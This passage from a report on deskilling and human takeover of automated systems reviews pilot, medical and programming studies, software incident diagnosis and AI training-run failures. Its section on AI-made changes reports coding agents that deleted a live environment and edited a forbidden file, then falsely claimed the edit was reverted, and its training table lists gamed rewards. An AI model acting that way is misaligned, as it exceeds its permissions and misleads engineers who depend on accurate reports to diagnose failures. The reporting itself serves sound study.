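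Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to the habit of treating operators as components whose variability engineers should reduce. They argue that few of the usual safety measures would work if people did not vary what they do to fill the gaps in a design. They do not dispute that people lose skills, and they repeat Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. But they say she did not explicitly address the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave everything else unchanged. If the rest of the work changes too, an account of lost skills may overlook what the new job teaches.

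Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Pilots and airlines did not know the software existed. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no additional training, and Hollnagel and Dekker describe this insistence as directly implicated in two fatal accidents. The pilots had never had the chance to learn how the software worked, so they could not have forgotten it. Knowledge of a system can therefore fail to form even without years of passive monitoring.

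### What airline pilots retain

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and navigates along it. The researchers varied how much automation each pilot could use. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

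Hand-flying, which is skill-based performance, held up fairly well. On arrival at the airport, pilots using the autopilot missed none of their course assignments, 8% of their speed assignments and 2% of their altitude assignments. Without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make, they missed 2%, 15% and 10%, respectively. The study found no significant association between automation and performance during arrival, but with only 16 pilots it could have missed a modest effect. Only two of the pilots said they practised flying without these aids at least sometimes.

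Pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight management computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to give up the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. All but one still knew how to tune and use the old radio beacons. The serious errors came when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

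Most of that navigation was still rule-based. The chart listed the steps, but the pilots failed to apply them at the right time. The researchers came closer to testing knowledge-based reasoning when they secretly disabled the system that warns crews of instrument failures and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
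| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not work out what was wrong soon enough to avoid the consequences. The cockpit had other working instruments that would have revealed the altimeter and heading indicator faults. All five pilots who did not compare altimeters strayed from their altitude. Comparing airspeed readings could not help because all of them were wrong. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

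These faults were unfamiliar to many of the pilots but not novel, since designers had foreseen them and built a warning system that the researchers had to switch off. Without it, the pilots had to reason about conflicting evidence, so this is the part of the study most relevant to takeover. It is less certain whether the results show decay, because Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots earlier in their careers and relied on their recollection that they had once had considerable training. Three of the 16 did not report such training in puzzling instrument readings and may never have learned to deal with them.

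In an older experiment summarised by Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills were surprisingly resistant to forgetting if the pilots had learned them well, but cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, visualising the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly. This is good evidence of decay, but these pilots had stopped flying completely, whereas an airline pilot can still follow what the automation is doing.

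Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during an airspeed fault (0.76). This is some evidence that automation does less harm to people who use the time it frees to keep track of the flight. But with 16 pilots the correlations are imprecise, and perhaps more skilled pilots find it easier to stay interested.

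### Losing track of the current state

A person can also be slow to recover from a failure without having forgotten anything. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening and what it implied) took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people probably lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing of information, and that the amount of control they kept strongly affected how much they lost.

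This result supports Bainbridge's claim that people have to work to build a sense of a system's current state. It cannot show that people lose their long-term models of the system, because the effect appeared within the experiment itself. Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people resumed making decisions, not whether they could explain a failure they had never seen before.

Strauch describes a related result from Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected failures better than people monitoring an automated one. A person controlling the system by hand feels it respond differently when a part fails, a cue that someone monitoring it doesn't get. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment on sharing a task between the person and the computer to keep the operator involved.

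NASA slides on why airline accidents continue likewise separate loss of awareness from loss of skill. They list crews that fail to make sense of the situation before it is too late, with Asiana flight 214 as the example, and list atrophied skills as a separate entry. The difference matters for takeover because a good briefing might restore awareness within minutes but cannot replace a system model that an operator has lost or never had.

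### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The most direct evidence of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. Doctors performing a colonoscopy search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

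Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may still have known how to find adenomas but searched less carefully after getting used to help, and that change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

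Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. In their Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last.

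The two results are closer than they seem. The interval for experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss remains possible. The Polish estimate is a 31% fall in the odds, with an interval of 11% to 47% that overlaps the Norwegian one. The trials also counted different things, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the final period. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether using AI reduces unaided detection at all.

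Finding a polyp relies mostly on practised looking and recognition. In Rasmussen's terms, these are skill-based and rule-based, so neither study measured knowledge-based reasoning. A doctor could get worse at spotting polyps while still understanding the disease as well as ever, or the reverse.

Some evidence suggests that training with AI even benefits beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and reported better quality measures for those trained with AI. An AI tool that marks a polyp on the screen gives the trainee immediate feedback on where to look, which is one of Bainbridge's conditions for learning. But six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between the doctors.

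### Learning to program with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, comes closest to measuring whether people form a system model at all. The researchers gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half were randomly assigned to work with an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone had web search and up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

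Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, 25% did so despite a warning, and the researchers then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

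The quiz asked people to find errors in code, read code and explain the library's concepts, and the gap between the groups was largest in finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the group without AI had dealt with more errors, a median of three per person compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors forced people to understand how Trio schedules its operations. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people develop knowledge by using it and getting feedback, since the assistant had removed much of the feedback.

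From the recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
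| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. Each pattern included only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little. The low scores among people who relied on the assistant for debugging are still striking, because a takeover would require them to debug.

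This is the only one of the four main studies designed to test whether automation keeps knowledge from forming, and the only one that directly tested understanding of how a system works. But a quiz after at most 35 minutes of work with the library is a much weaker test than diagnosing an unforeseen failure as it happens. The programmers also had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that depended on it, and those who used AI might catch up in their second week.

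Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests and those with access to an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains without it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons between ways of using AI have the same weakness as the six patterns, but they also suggest that the harm comes from handing over the reasoning, which people can avoid while still using AI.

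### Non-formation in AI development

At AI companies, the former manual operators are the engineers who wrote training code and ran experiments before AI systems did much of either. By Anthropic's own figures, that period ended recently. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude was leading.

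The two figures suggest that opportunities to learn by doing could shrink quickly, though neither measures what the staff understand. Someone who joined before 2025 probably learned the company's code largely by writing it, while a newcomer in late 2026 may mostly read and approve it. But an engineer who specifies a change carefully and reviews it line by line may know it well, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

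Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without direct human involvement. They warn that users may never develop the foundational skills they need to take over. They also cite research on experienced developers who assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and who became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, none of which follows engineers long enough to see whether they become worse at dealing with failures.

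Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than the chat assistant they tested. Writing a question makes a person think about the problem, and an agent that works largely on its own requires fewer questions. The prediction is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

AI-built systems could make it even less likely that operators form system knowledge in the first place. Bainbridge's former manual operators had controlled the same process before the computer did, but if an AI system designs a training pipeline from scratch, nobody has ever run that pipeline by hand. A senior engineer knows how training works in general but may not know why this pipeline has the parts it has, and so cannot teach that to a successor. Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate for them, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for choosing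 which decisions to accept.

Supervision may build useful knowledge of another kind. An engineer directing several agents could see more of the whole system than one who spends a month writing a single module, and could learn where agents tend to go wrong. Shen and Tamkin expect low-level code writing to become less important than high-level design, and they left code writing out of their quiz. In terms of the abstraction hierarchy, a supervising engineer might gain knowledge at the upper levels while losing it at the lower ones. The upper-level knowledge could be enough to decide that a run should stop, but finding the cause of a novel failure usually requires knowing how the levels are linked. None of the four main studies tested whether supervisors learn those links.

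Supervisors probably learn more about a system when they have to intervene often. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it in their normal work. An AI system that makes mistakes every day also keeps its supervisors in practice, but they lose that practice as the system makes fewer mistakes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people.

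## How software engineers diagnose outages they have not seen before

Large internet services go wrong often, so the engineers who run them get much of the practice that people lose when they monitor reliable automation. SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Ohio State University researchers and the companies Etsy, IBM and IEX, judged that without engineers' constant attention most such services would stop working within weeks, and all of them within a year. Yet these systems still regularly surprise their engineers, mainly because software changes so often that what an engineer knew about it last month may no longer be true.

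In March 2017, the consortium's members met in New York, where each company presented a failure that its engineers had contained. They named their report after Stella, a winter storm that kept some of them there an extra night.

### The line of representation

The STELLA report's central drawing shows people above a horizontal line and the running software and hardware below it. The line consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. Nobody can see or touch what is below the line, so an engineer types a command, reads a log or looks at a graph, and infers from these what the software is doing. The crew at Three Mile Island similarly had to infer the state of the cooling loop from gauges.

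Engineers infer the cause of an unfamiliar outage from their mental model of the system. SNAFUcatchers held that every such model is incomplete, contains errors and soon goes stale, and that no two people have the same one. Engineers therefore have to keep their own models good enough to work with and understand how their colleagues see the system.

In one of the workshop's cases, a team setting up a single test server changed an automated recipe to install the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. They believed the change could not affect any other machine, but an update process that ran every ten minutes picked up the recipe and began installing the new version on several hundred live servers, where it failed to start. Because the updates were staggered, the site lost servers gradually, and the team had to ask how many more it could lose and still stay up while they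 diagnosed the problem. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache and stopped working. The site survived on a few servers whose update process happened to be broken, which the team discovered only in the review afterwards.

The report opens with Woods' theorem, named after David Woods, the Ohio State professor who supervised the report. According to the theorem, the accuracy of any single agent's model of a system falls rapidly as the system grows more complex. This is an observation about people at work and has not been proved. The report gives no measure of complexity or accuracy, so the rate of decline is unspecified.

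All three teams discovered that their systems did not work as they had thought, which fits the theorem. But incidents are a biased sample, because they tend to surprise people where somebody's model is wrong. They would reveal flawed models even among engineers who were right about almost everything else. The theorem also concerns the whole system, and an engineer can know one service very well but be unable to predict how it will interact with fifty others.

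### Three lines of work during an outage

In anomaly response, engineers do three things at the same time. They keep updating the set of findings that need an explanation. What counts as a finding depends on what they expected, so heavy traffic at three in the morning is an anomaly only to someone who knows that nights are usually quiet. They also generate and test hypotheses that would explain the findings. And they keep revising their plans for keeping the service running, limiting the damage and fixing the fault.

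Each line of work affects the others. Restarting a server may help users, but it also tests whether the server was the problem, and it may produce new symptoms to explain. Allspaw, in *Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents*, takes a diagram of this cycle from a 1991 NASA memorandum and distinguishes diagnostic activities from therapeutic ones, although a single action, such as a restart, can be both.

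Hochstein (2026), in *Dear researchers*, a reliability engineer's plea for more research on his job, explains that debugging aims to find the source of a problem and fix it permanently, while incident response aims to get the system healthy as quickly as possible. During an outage, engineers will undo a recent change on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging.

Hochstein's example is an outage at the social media company Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service was sending requests that each listed 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own network connection at the same time. Each connection needs a numbered port, and one address has at most 65,535 ports, so four requests of 20,000 items could use them all. The failures then produced a large number of error messages, which led to a memory shortage, and the operating system kept killing the service.

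Bluesky's engineers restored service before they knew about the oversized requests. They spread the connections over local addresses picked at random from a range of more than 16 million, which multiplied the number of available ports. Engineer Jim Calabro called this fix "insane but did the job", and the team removed it after repairing the underlying fault. Earlier, the company's status page had wrongly blamed an outside provider because Calabro had seen substantial packet loss in network traces. The loss was real, but it had not caused the outage. Hochstein points out that the normal rate of errors is never zero, so engineers always find some that are unrelated to the incident. In his experience, a diagnosis from an AI tool is one more signal that engineers have to weigh.

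### An hour of widespread latency

*Approaching Overload* (Grayson, 2019) reports on four incidents at companies in the consortium. Grayson used chat logs to trace when engineers proposed, changed or dropped a hypothesis, and matched these moments to the warning signs the engineers saw and the actions they took.

One incident involved a website with two data centres. Each had kept its own backups until engineers set the centres to send their backups to each other. A few days later, before dawn, an automatic alert went to the engineer on call for the site's search system.

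| Time | Findings | Explanations | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Delays and connection errors in search, the website, the monitoring charts and memcache, a store of frequently used data | A fault in one of two nearly identical groups of servers | Switch groups, then quickly abandon the idea |
| About 30 minutes | Repeated connection errors to search and memcache | Memcache is slowing everything down, or the network is | Debate the two theories and look for evidence |
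| Later | Unusually heavy network traffic | The link between the data centres is overloaded | Drop the memcache theory |
| About an hour | The errors have stopped for no obvious reason | The new backup arrangement filled the link | Return to the old arrangement |

The memcache theory was reasonable because the search and operations engineers could see that memcache was failing. But they had little access to network data, so they could not tell whether memcache was the cause or another symptom. A network engineer with that access found the heavy traffic and rejected the theory. He mainly contributed a measurement that the others could not make.

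In terms of the abstraction hierarchy, the engineers had been looking at components, but the broken constraint was on a flow. The link could carry only so much data, and nothing limited how much the backups sent. Its designers had allowed possible inputs of several times its capacity because normal use stayed far below that level. When the backups filled the link, everything else that needed it slowed down.

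The backup change was hard to connect with the outage because the backups ran weekly, and the system worked normally for days until the first one started. An engineer remembered the change only after the errors had stopped, so undoing it did not end the outage and could not immediately confirm the explanation. The traffic data and the timing supported the explanation. Undoing the change was still useful because it probably prevented the next weekly backup from overloading the link again.

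In another incident, a custom email system alerted a product engineer that connections to a group of servers were failing intermittently. The usual alarms had not gone off and the usual logs showed no errors. Somebody remembered that a recent rule in the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, diverted a little traffic to test machines. The team removed the test machines, but the errors continued.

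A network engineer with access to the load balancer then found an older rule on the same servers. He removed both rules and the errors stopped. He and the engineer who had added the newer rule concluded that this rule had somehow reactivated the old one, which was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. Neither could explain why, since the rules should have been independent, and the team never reached a firm consensus. Because the network engineer had removed both rules together, the team could not tell from the recovery what each had contributed.

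This result is encouraging for human takeover because the engineers could restore the service without a complete explanation. They did need to know that the load balancer had rules, who could inspect them, and that removing them was safe. The same interaction could also happen again if someone later added a similar rule.

### When different models help

Rasmussen found that one person tends to stay with a single explanation. A group whose members have different mental models can pursue several at once. In the latency case, some engineers investigated memcache while others investigated the network, so the team did not have to start again when the memcache theory failed. In the case of the disappearing requests, engineers returned to old ideas and combined them with new ones.

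This works only if someone in the group can supply the missing information. In the STELLA workshop's Logstash case, a normally reliable system took far too long to start, and even a simple command on the main server took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual on that server, the other servers or the internal network. The cause was Logstash, a downstream program that received log messages but was accepting them only occasionally, so unsent messages had piled up on the main server. A security tool there logged every command, so each command an engineer typed to investigate hung while the tool tried to write to the blocked log.

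Nobody considered a cause further along the chain until late in the response. Adding people with the same blind spot would not have helped much. Comparing the number of messages the server produced with the number Logstash processed, like a mass balance for a tank, might have revealed the backlog.

The engineers needed the logging system to find out why it was not working. SNAFUcatchers call this type of circular dependence a strange loop, and all three workshop cases had one. Strange loops matter for any fallback that relies on people, because a fault can disable the tools that people would use to take over.

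### What coordination and commitment cost

Bringing in more people also takes effort. A newcomer has to learn what happened before the failure and what others have tried, with what results. The people who can explain this are usually the ones closest to solving the problem, and managers also want estimates from them. SNAFUcatchers observed that the number of responders starts at one or two and rises quickly, which makes it harder to keep track of who is doing what.

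Engineers usually need help to resolve an unfamiliar outage. In *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations*, Wettick (2024) studied four incidents, and in all of them the original responders had to recruit more people to restore the system. They relied on past experience and personal relationships to find the right people. One tactic for getting colleagues' attention was to share a "scary" graph. A company can therefore lose time even when its staff have all the necessary knowledge, because the person on call doesn't know whom to ask.

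Teams also have to commit to a hypothesis before they are sure of it. In the Logstash case, the problem seemed to disappear when the engineers switched to a backup server. This could easily have convinced them that the original server was at fault, but then the backup slowed down too.

But it is sometimes better to act before the cause is certain. The third workshop team ran Travis CI, a service that hundreds of other teams used to build and test software. It had stopped responding, and restarting parts of it helped only briefly. The engineers suspected a message queue hosted by an outside company, although the queue's console showed it was healthy and the company assured them that nothing was wrong. They moved to a new queue anyway, and the service recovered. They would normally have used Travis CI itself to make the move, but the outage forced them to use a fallback method prepared in advance.

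In both cases, the engineers kept watching after a fix appeared to work, and so discovered that the first improvements were temporary. Reversible actions make this kind of checking possible. Moving a whole operation to a backup site during an outage may not be reversible, so acting on a wrong hypothesis there could do far more harm.

### Allspaw's heuristics

*Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015), a master's thesis, examines how engineers chose among hypotheses during one outage at the online marketplace Etsy. On 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, Etsy's homepage stopped showing personalised items. Allspaw reconstructed the response from chat transcripts, records of the graphs engineers had opened, the times of code changes, and interviews.

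A blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline of the outage, during which eight engineers discussed five hypotheses in about an hour. Reports of trouble began at 1:06 pm. At 1:18, someone noticed that requests for the homepage sidebar's data had become much slower, and at 1:24 the engineers discussed whether a featured shop was responsible. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to one shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to it, and they began to suspect the part of the sidebar that displayed blog posts. Etsy's software stored successful responses for reuse but not this type of error, so every page load sent a new request for the closed shop. The team unpublished the post and restored the rest of the sidebar between 2:00 and 2:15.

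Allspaw identified three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided the diagnosis:

1. Look first for a recent software change that coincides with the problem.
2. If no change fits, widen the search to anything that might have contributed.
3. Choose the direction that comes most easily to mind, because the symptoms resemble either a past case that was hard to diagnose or something that happened recently.

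He also found that when engineers changed code during the outage, they trusted review by colleagues more than automated tests. Twice they released a change without waiting for the tests to finish.

In Rasmussen's terms, the heuristics are rules about where to start looking when no rule fits the fault itself. Starting with recent changes makes sense because a system that worked yesterday and fails today has usually been changed, and because engineers can often undo a change without understanding what it did. That makes rollback attractive under time pressure.

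These cases show the heuristic's limits. At Etsy, the trigger was a closed shop and a blog post, not new code. In the latency case, the responsible change was several days old. One company that SNAFUcatchers described updated its site as often as 20 times a day, and at that rate a four-day-old change would be followed by about 80 newer ones. The third heuristic is also risky with a novel failure, because a resemblance to an old case can lead engineers to take the same "familiar association short cut" that Hollnagel and colleagues described in reactor operators.

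This evidence comes from only a few incidents, which the companies involved volunteered. The STELLA teams chose cases they had handled successfully, so those cases are weak evidence of how often the same methods fail. Grayson selected incidents for overload and difficult diagnosis, and acknowledged that she had chat data but no direct records of the systems. Chat logs also don't include what engineers thought or tried but didn't type. Allspaw studied one outage, at a company where he has served as chief technology officer.

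Two studies used larger collections of cases. Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, analysed 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. Maguire, in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, used 62 cases at four organisations to study coordination. Even a large set of cases does not show how much faster a team with better models of the system would have been, because nobody can rerun the same outage with a different team.

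### When AI makes the change

Recent changes are easier to investigate if somebody remembers making them. The engineer who added the new load-balancer rule helped work out what went wrong with it, and an engineer connected the backups to the latency from memory. An AI agent can make a change that nobody on the team wrote or thought through.

Reports about Amazon have drawn the most attention to this risk, but the company disputes much of their content. According to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes in December 2025. The tool reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder, citing the same report, adds that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their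 changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times's unnamed sources, who described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. But it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

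Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro made the change. The disagreement is mostly over what to call the cause. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can delete an environment only if someone has given it permission. SNAFUcatchers likewise found that each anomaly they studied needed several contributing factors to occur. Without a public technical report, outsiders can't tell how Amazon's engineers diagnosed the problem or why recovery took as long as reported.

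The dispute over Amazon's retail website is harder to resolve. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including six hours when shoppers could not check out. The Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* quotes another line from the briefing, which described best practices and safeguards for generative AI tools as "not yet fully established".

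Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements and pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The public evidence does not confirm that AI-written code caused any of these outages.

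Amazon's own account is still relevant to Woods' theorem. The wiki was an outdated written model of the system, and an engineer acted on advice that the AI tool drew from it. The advice looked current, but it gave the engineer no independent view of the system.

It is also unclear whether AI-written changes are generally worse than human ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 proposed code changes from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working on the same projects, and tracked the accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. The study did not measure outages, but its results are a reason not to treat all AI-written code as equally risky.

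In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 in which the AI caused harm during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity, and more than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers do not measure how often agents fail.

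Some of the failures would interfere with diagnosis itself. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure, and it chose an expensive configuration for something that should have cost about $30. No alarm went off, and the developer found out only six months later, from a $2,400 bill, when the change was no longer recent.

In another case, a developer told an agent to add new code to a live service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reverted the file and that a comparison showed no changes, but its edits were still in place. Anyone who started the diagnosis by looking at recent changes and trusted the agent's account of them would have ruled out the file that was causing the failure.

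## Diagnosing failures in large AI training runs and model serving

A training run can go wrong for days while every chip works and the loss keeps falling. The damage may appear only when somebody tests the model, whereas engineers usually learn of a website outage within minutes. Mistakes are also expensive. According to *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026), training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices. At that rate, discarding a trillion tokens of training would waste about $380,000.

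### One loss curve, several causes

Engineers follow a training run mainly through its loss curve, a graph of the model's prediction error over time. A sudden rise in this error, called a loss spike, may reverse by itself or ruin the run. At least six kinds of fault can disturb the curve or occur while it still looks normal.

| Fault | Possible effect on the run | A check that can help identify it |
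| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed hardware | The run stops or slows down | Test each machine |
| Silently wrong arithmetic | A spike, slower learning or no visible effect | Repeat the calculation on another chip |
| Numerical instability | Repeated spikes, or a loss that never recovers | Track the size of the gradients and of the values inside the model |
| Bad or badly ordered data | A spike or a lasting shift | Measure the loss on text kept out of training |
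| Software error | Almost anything, including a smooth curve | Compare short runs with and without the suspect part |
| Gamed reward | The score rises but the work does not improve | Inspect what the model produces |

The last fault occurs in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model is trained on scores for its answers instead of on predicting text.

Different faults can look alike because the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.1 in one batch, the model may have become slightly worse on every token. The same rise would occur if the model were unchanged but 5% of the batch came from a garbled file with a loss of 4.0, since 95% of 2.0 plus 5% of 4.0 is 2.1. Engineers would have to repair the model in the first case but could ignore the spike in the second.

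Some spikes in a loss curve affect the reported figures but not the model. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used library for building AI models, ran a training job through 1,200 failures without using any saved copies of the model. The loss curve had many small spikes of this kind, each from a worker that was recovering and not contributing to the training at that moment.

A second measurement can help distinguish causes that look the same on the training loss curve. Marin is an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen. The training loss of its 32-billion-parameter model jumped to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there. The loss on text kept out of training did not change, so the team concluded that the data had shifted and the model was stable, although nobody had changed the data mixture.

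They already suspected the shuffle. To reorder *N* pieces of data, the software moved position *x* to (*ax* + *b*) mod *N*. With ten pieces, *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With *a* = 1, the order doesn't change. Both versions use every piece once, but a very small or very large *a* can leave similar documents next to each other, so the run passes through phases of similar text. Marin restarted from step 160,000 with a more thorough shuffle, and the shift did not recur.

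Silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error, is harder to isolate. Engineers can repeat a suspect calculation on another chip, but two healthy chips may disagree slightly if they add the same numbers in a different order, because computers round after each addition. To tell a small corruption from ordinary rounding, engineers need software that performs the same steps in the same order every time.

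Rounding can also cause problems on chips that work as designed, so replacing the chip would not help. If the rounding errors are mostly in one direction, they accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the weights may slowly grow until the training run becomes unstable.

### Failures that engineers handle by rule

Engineers do not need to find the cause of most interruptions to a training run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model, on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. For a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70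 times.

Two years later, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. Only three of them, fewer than 1%, needed significant manual intervention. People handled about a third of OPT's restarts, though the two counts are not strictly comparable because OPT's covers only hardware failures.

Automation works well here because the same action can fix failures with many causes. Moving a job to a healthy machine and resuming from a checkpoint works whether the old machine had a bad memory chip or a loose cable. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery as nearly automatic early in that run, when it used spare chips that Google could reclaim at any time. Keeping runs going has also become a specialty. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* at a leading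 conference on operating systems. Foreman (2026) planned a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, with 30 minutes on launching a run and 60 on keeping it going, including automatic restarts.

OPT's engineers had a rule for unstable training too. When the loss diverged, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Choosing the checkpoint took some knowledge of how the software behaved. OPT used 16-bit numbers, in which very small gradients can round to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to prevent this. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor collapsed and the outputs of the model's final layer surged. So they restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs would shrink.

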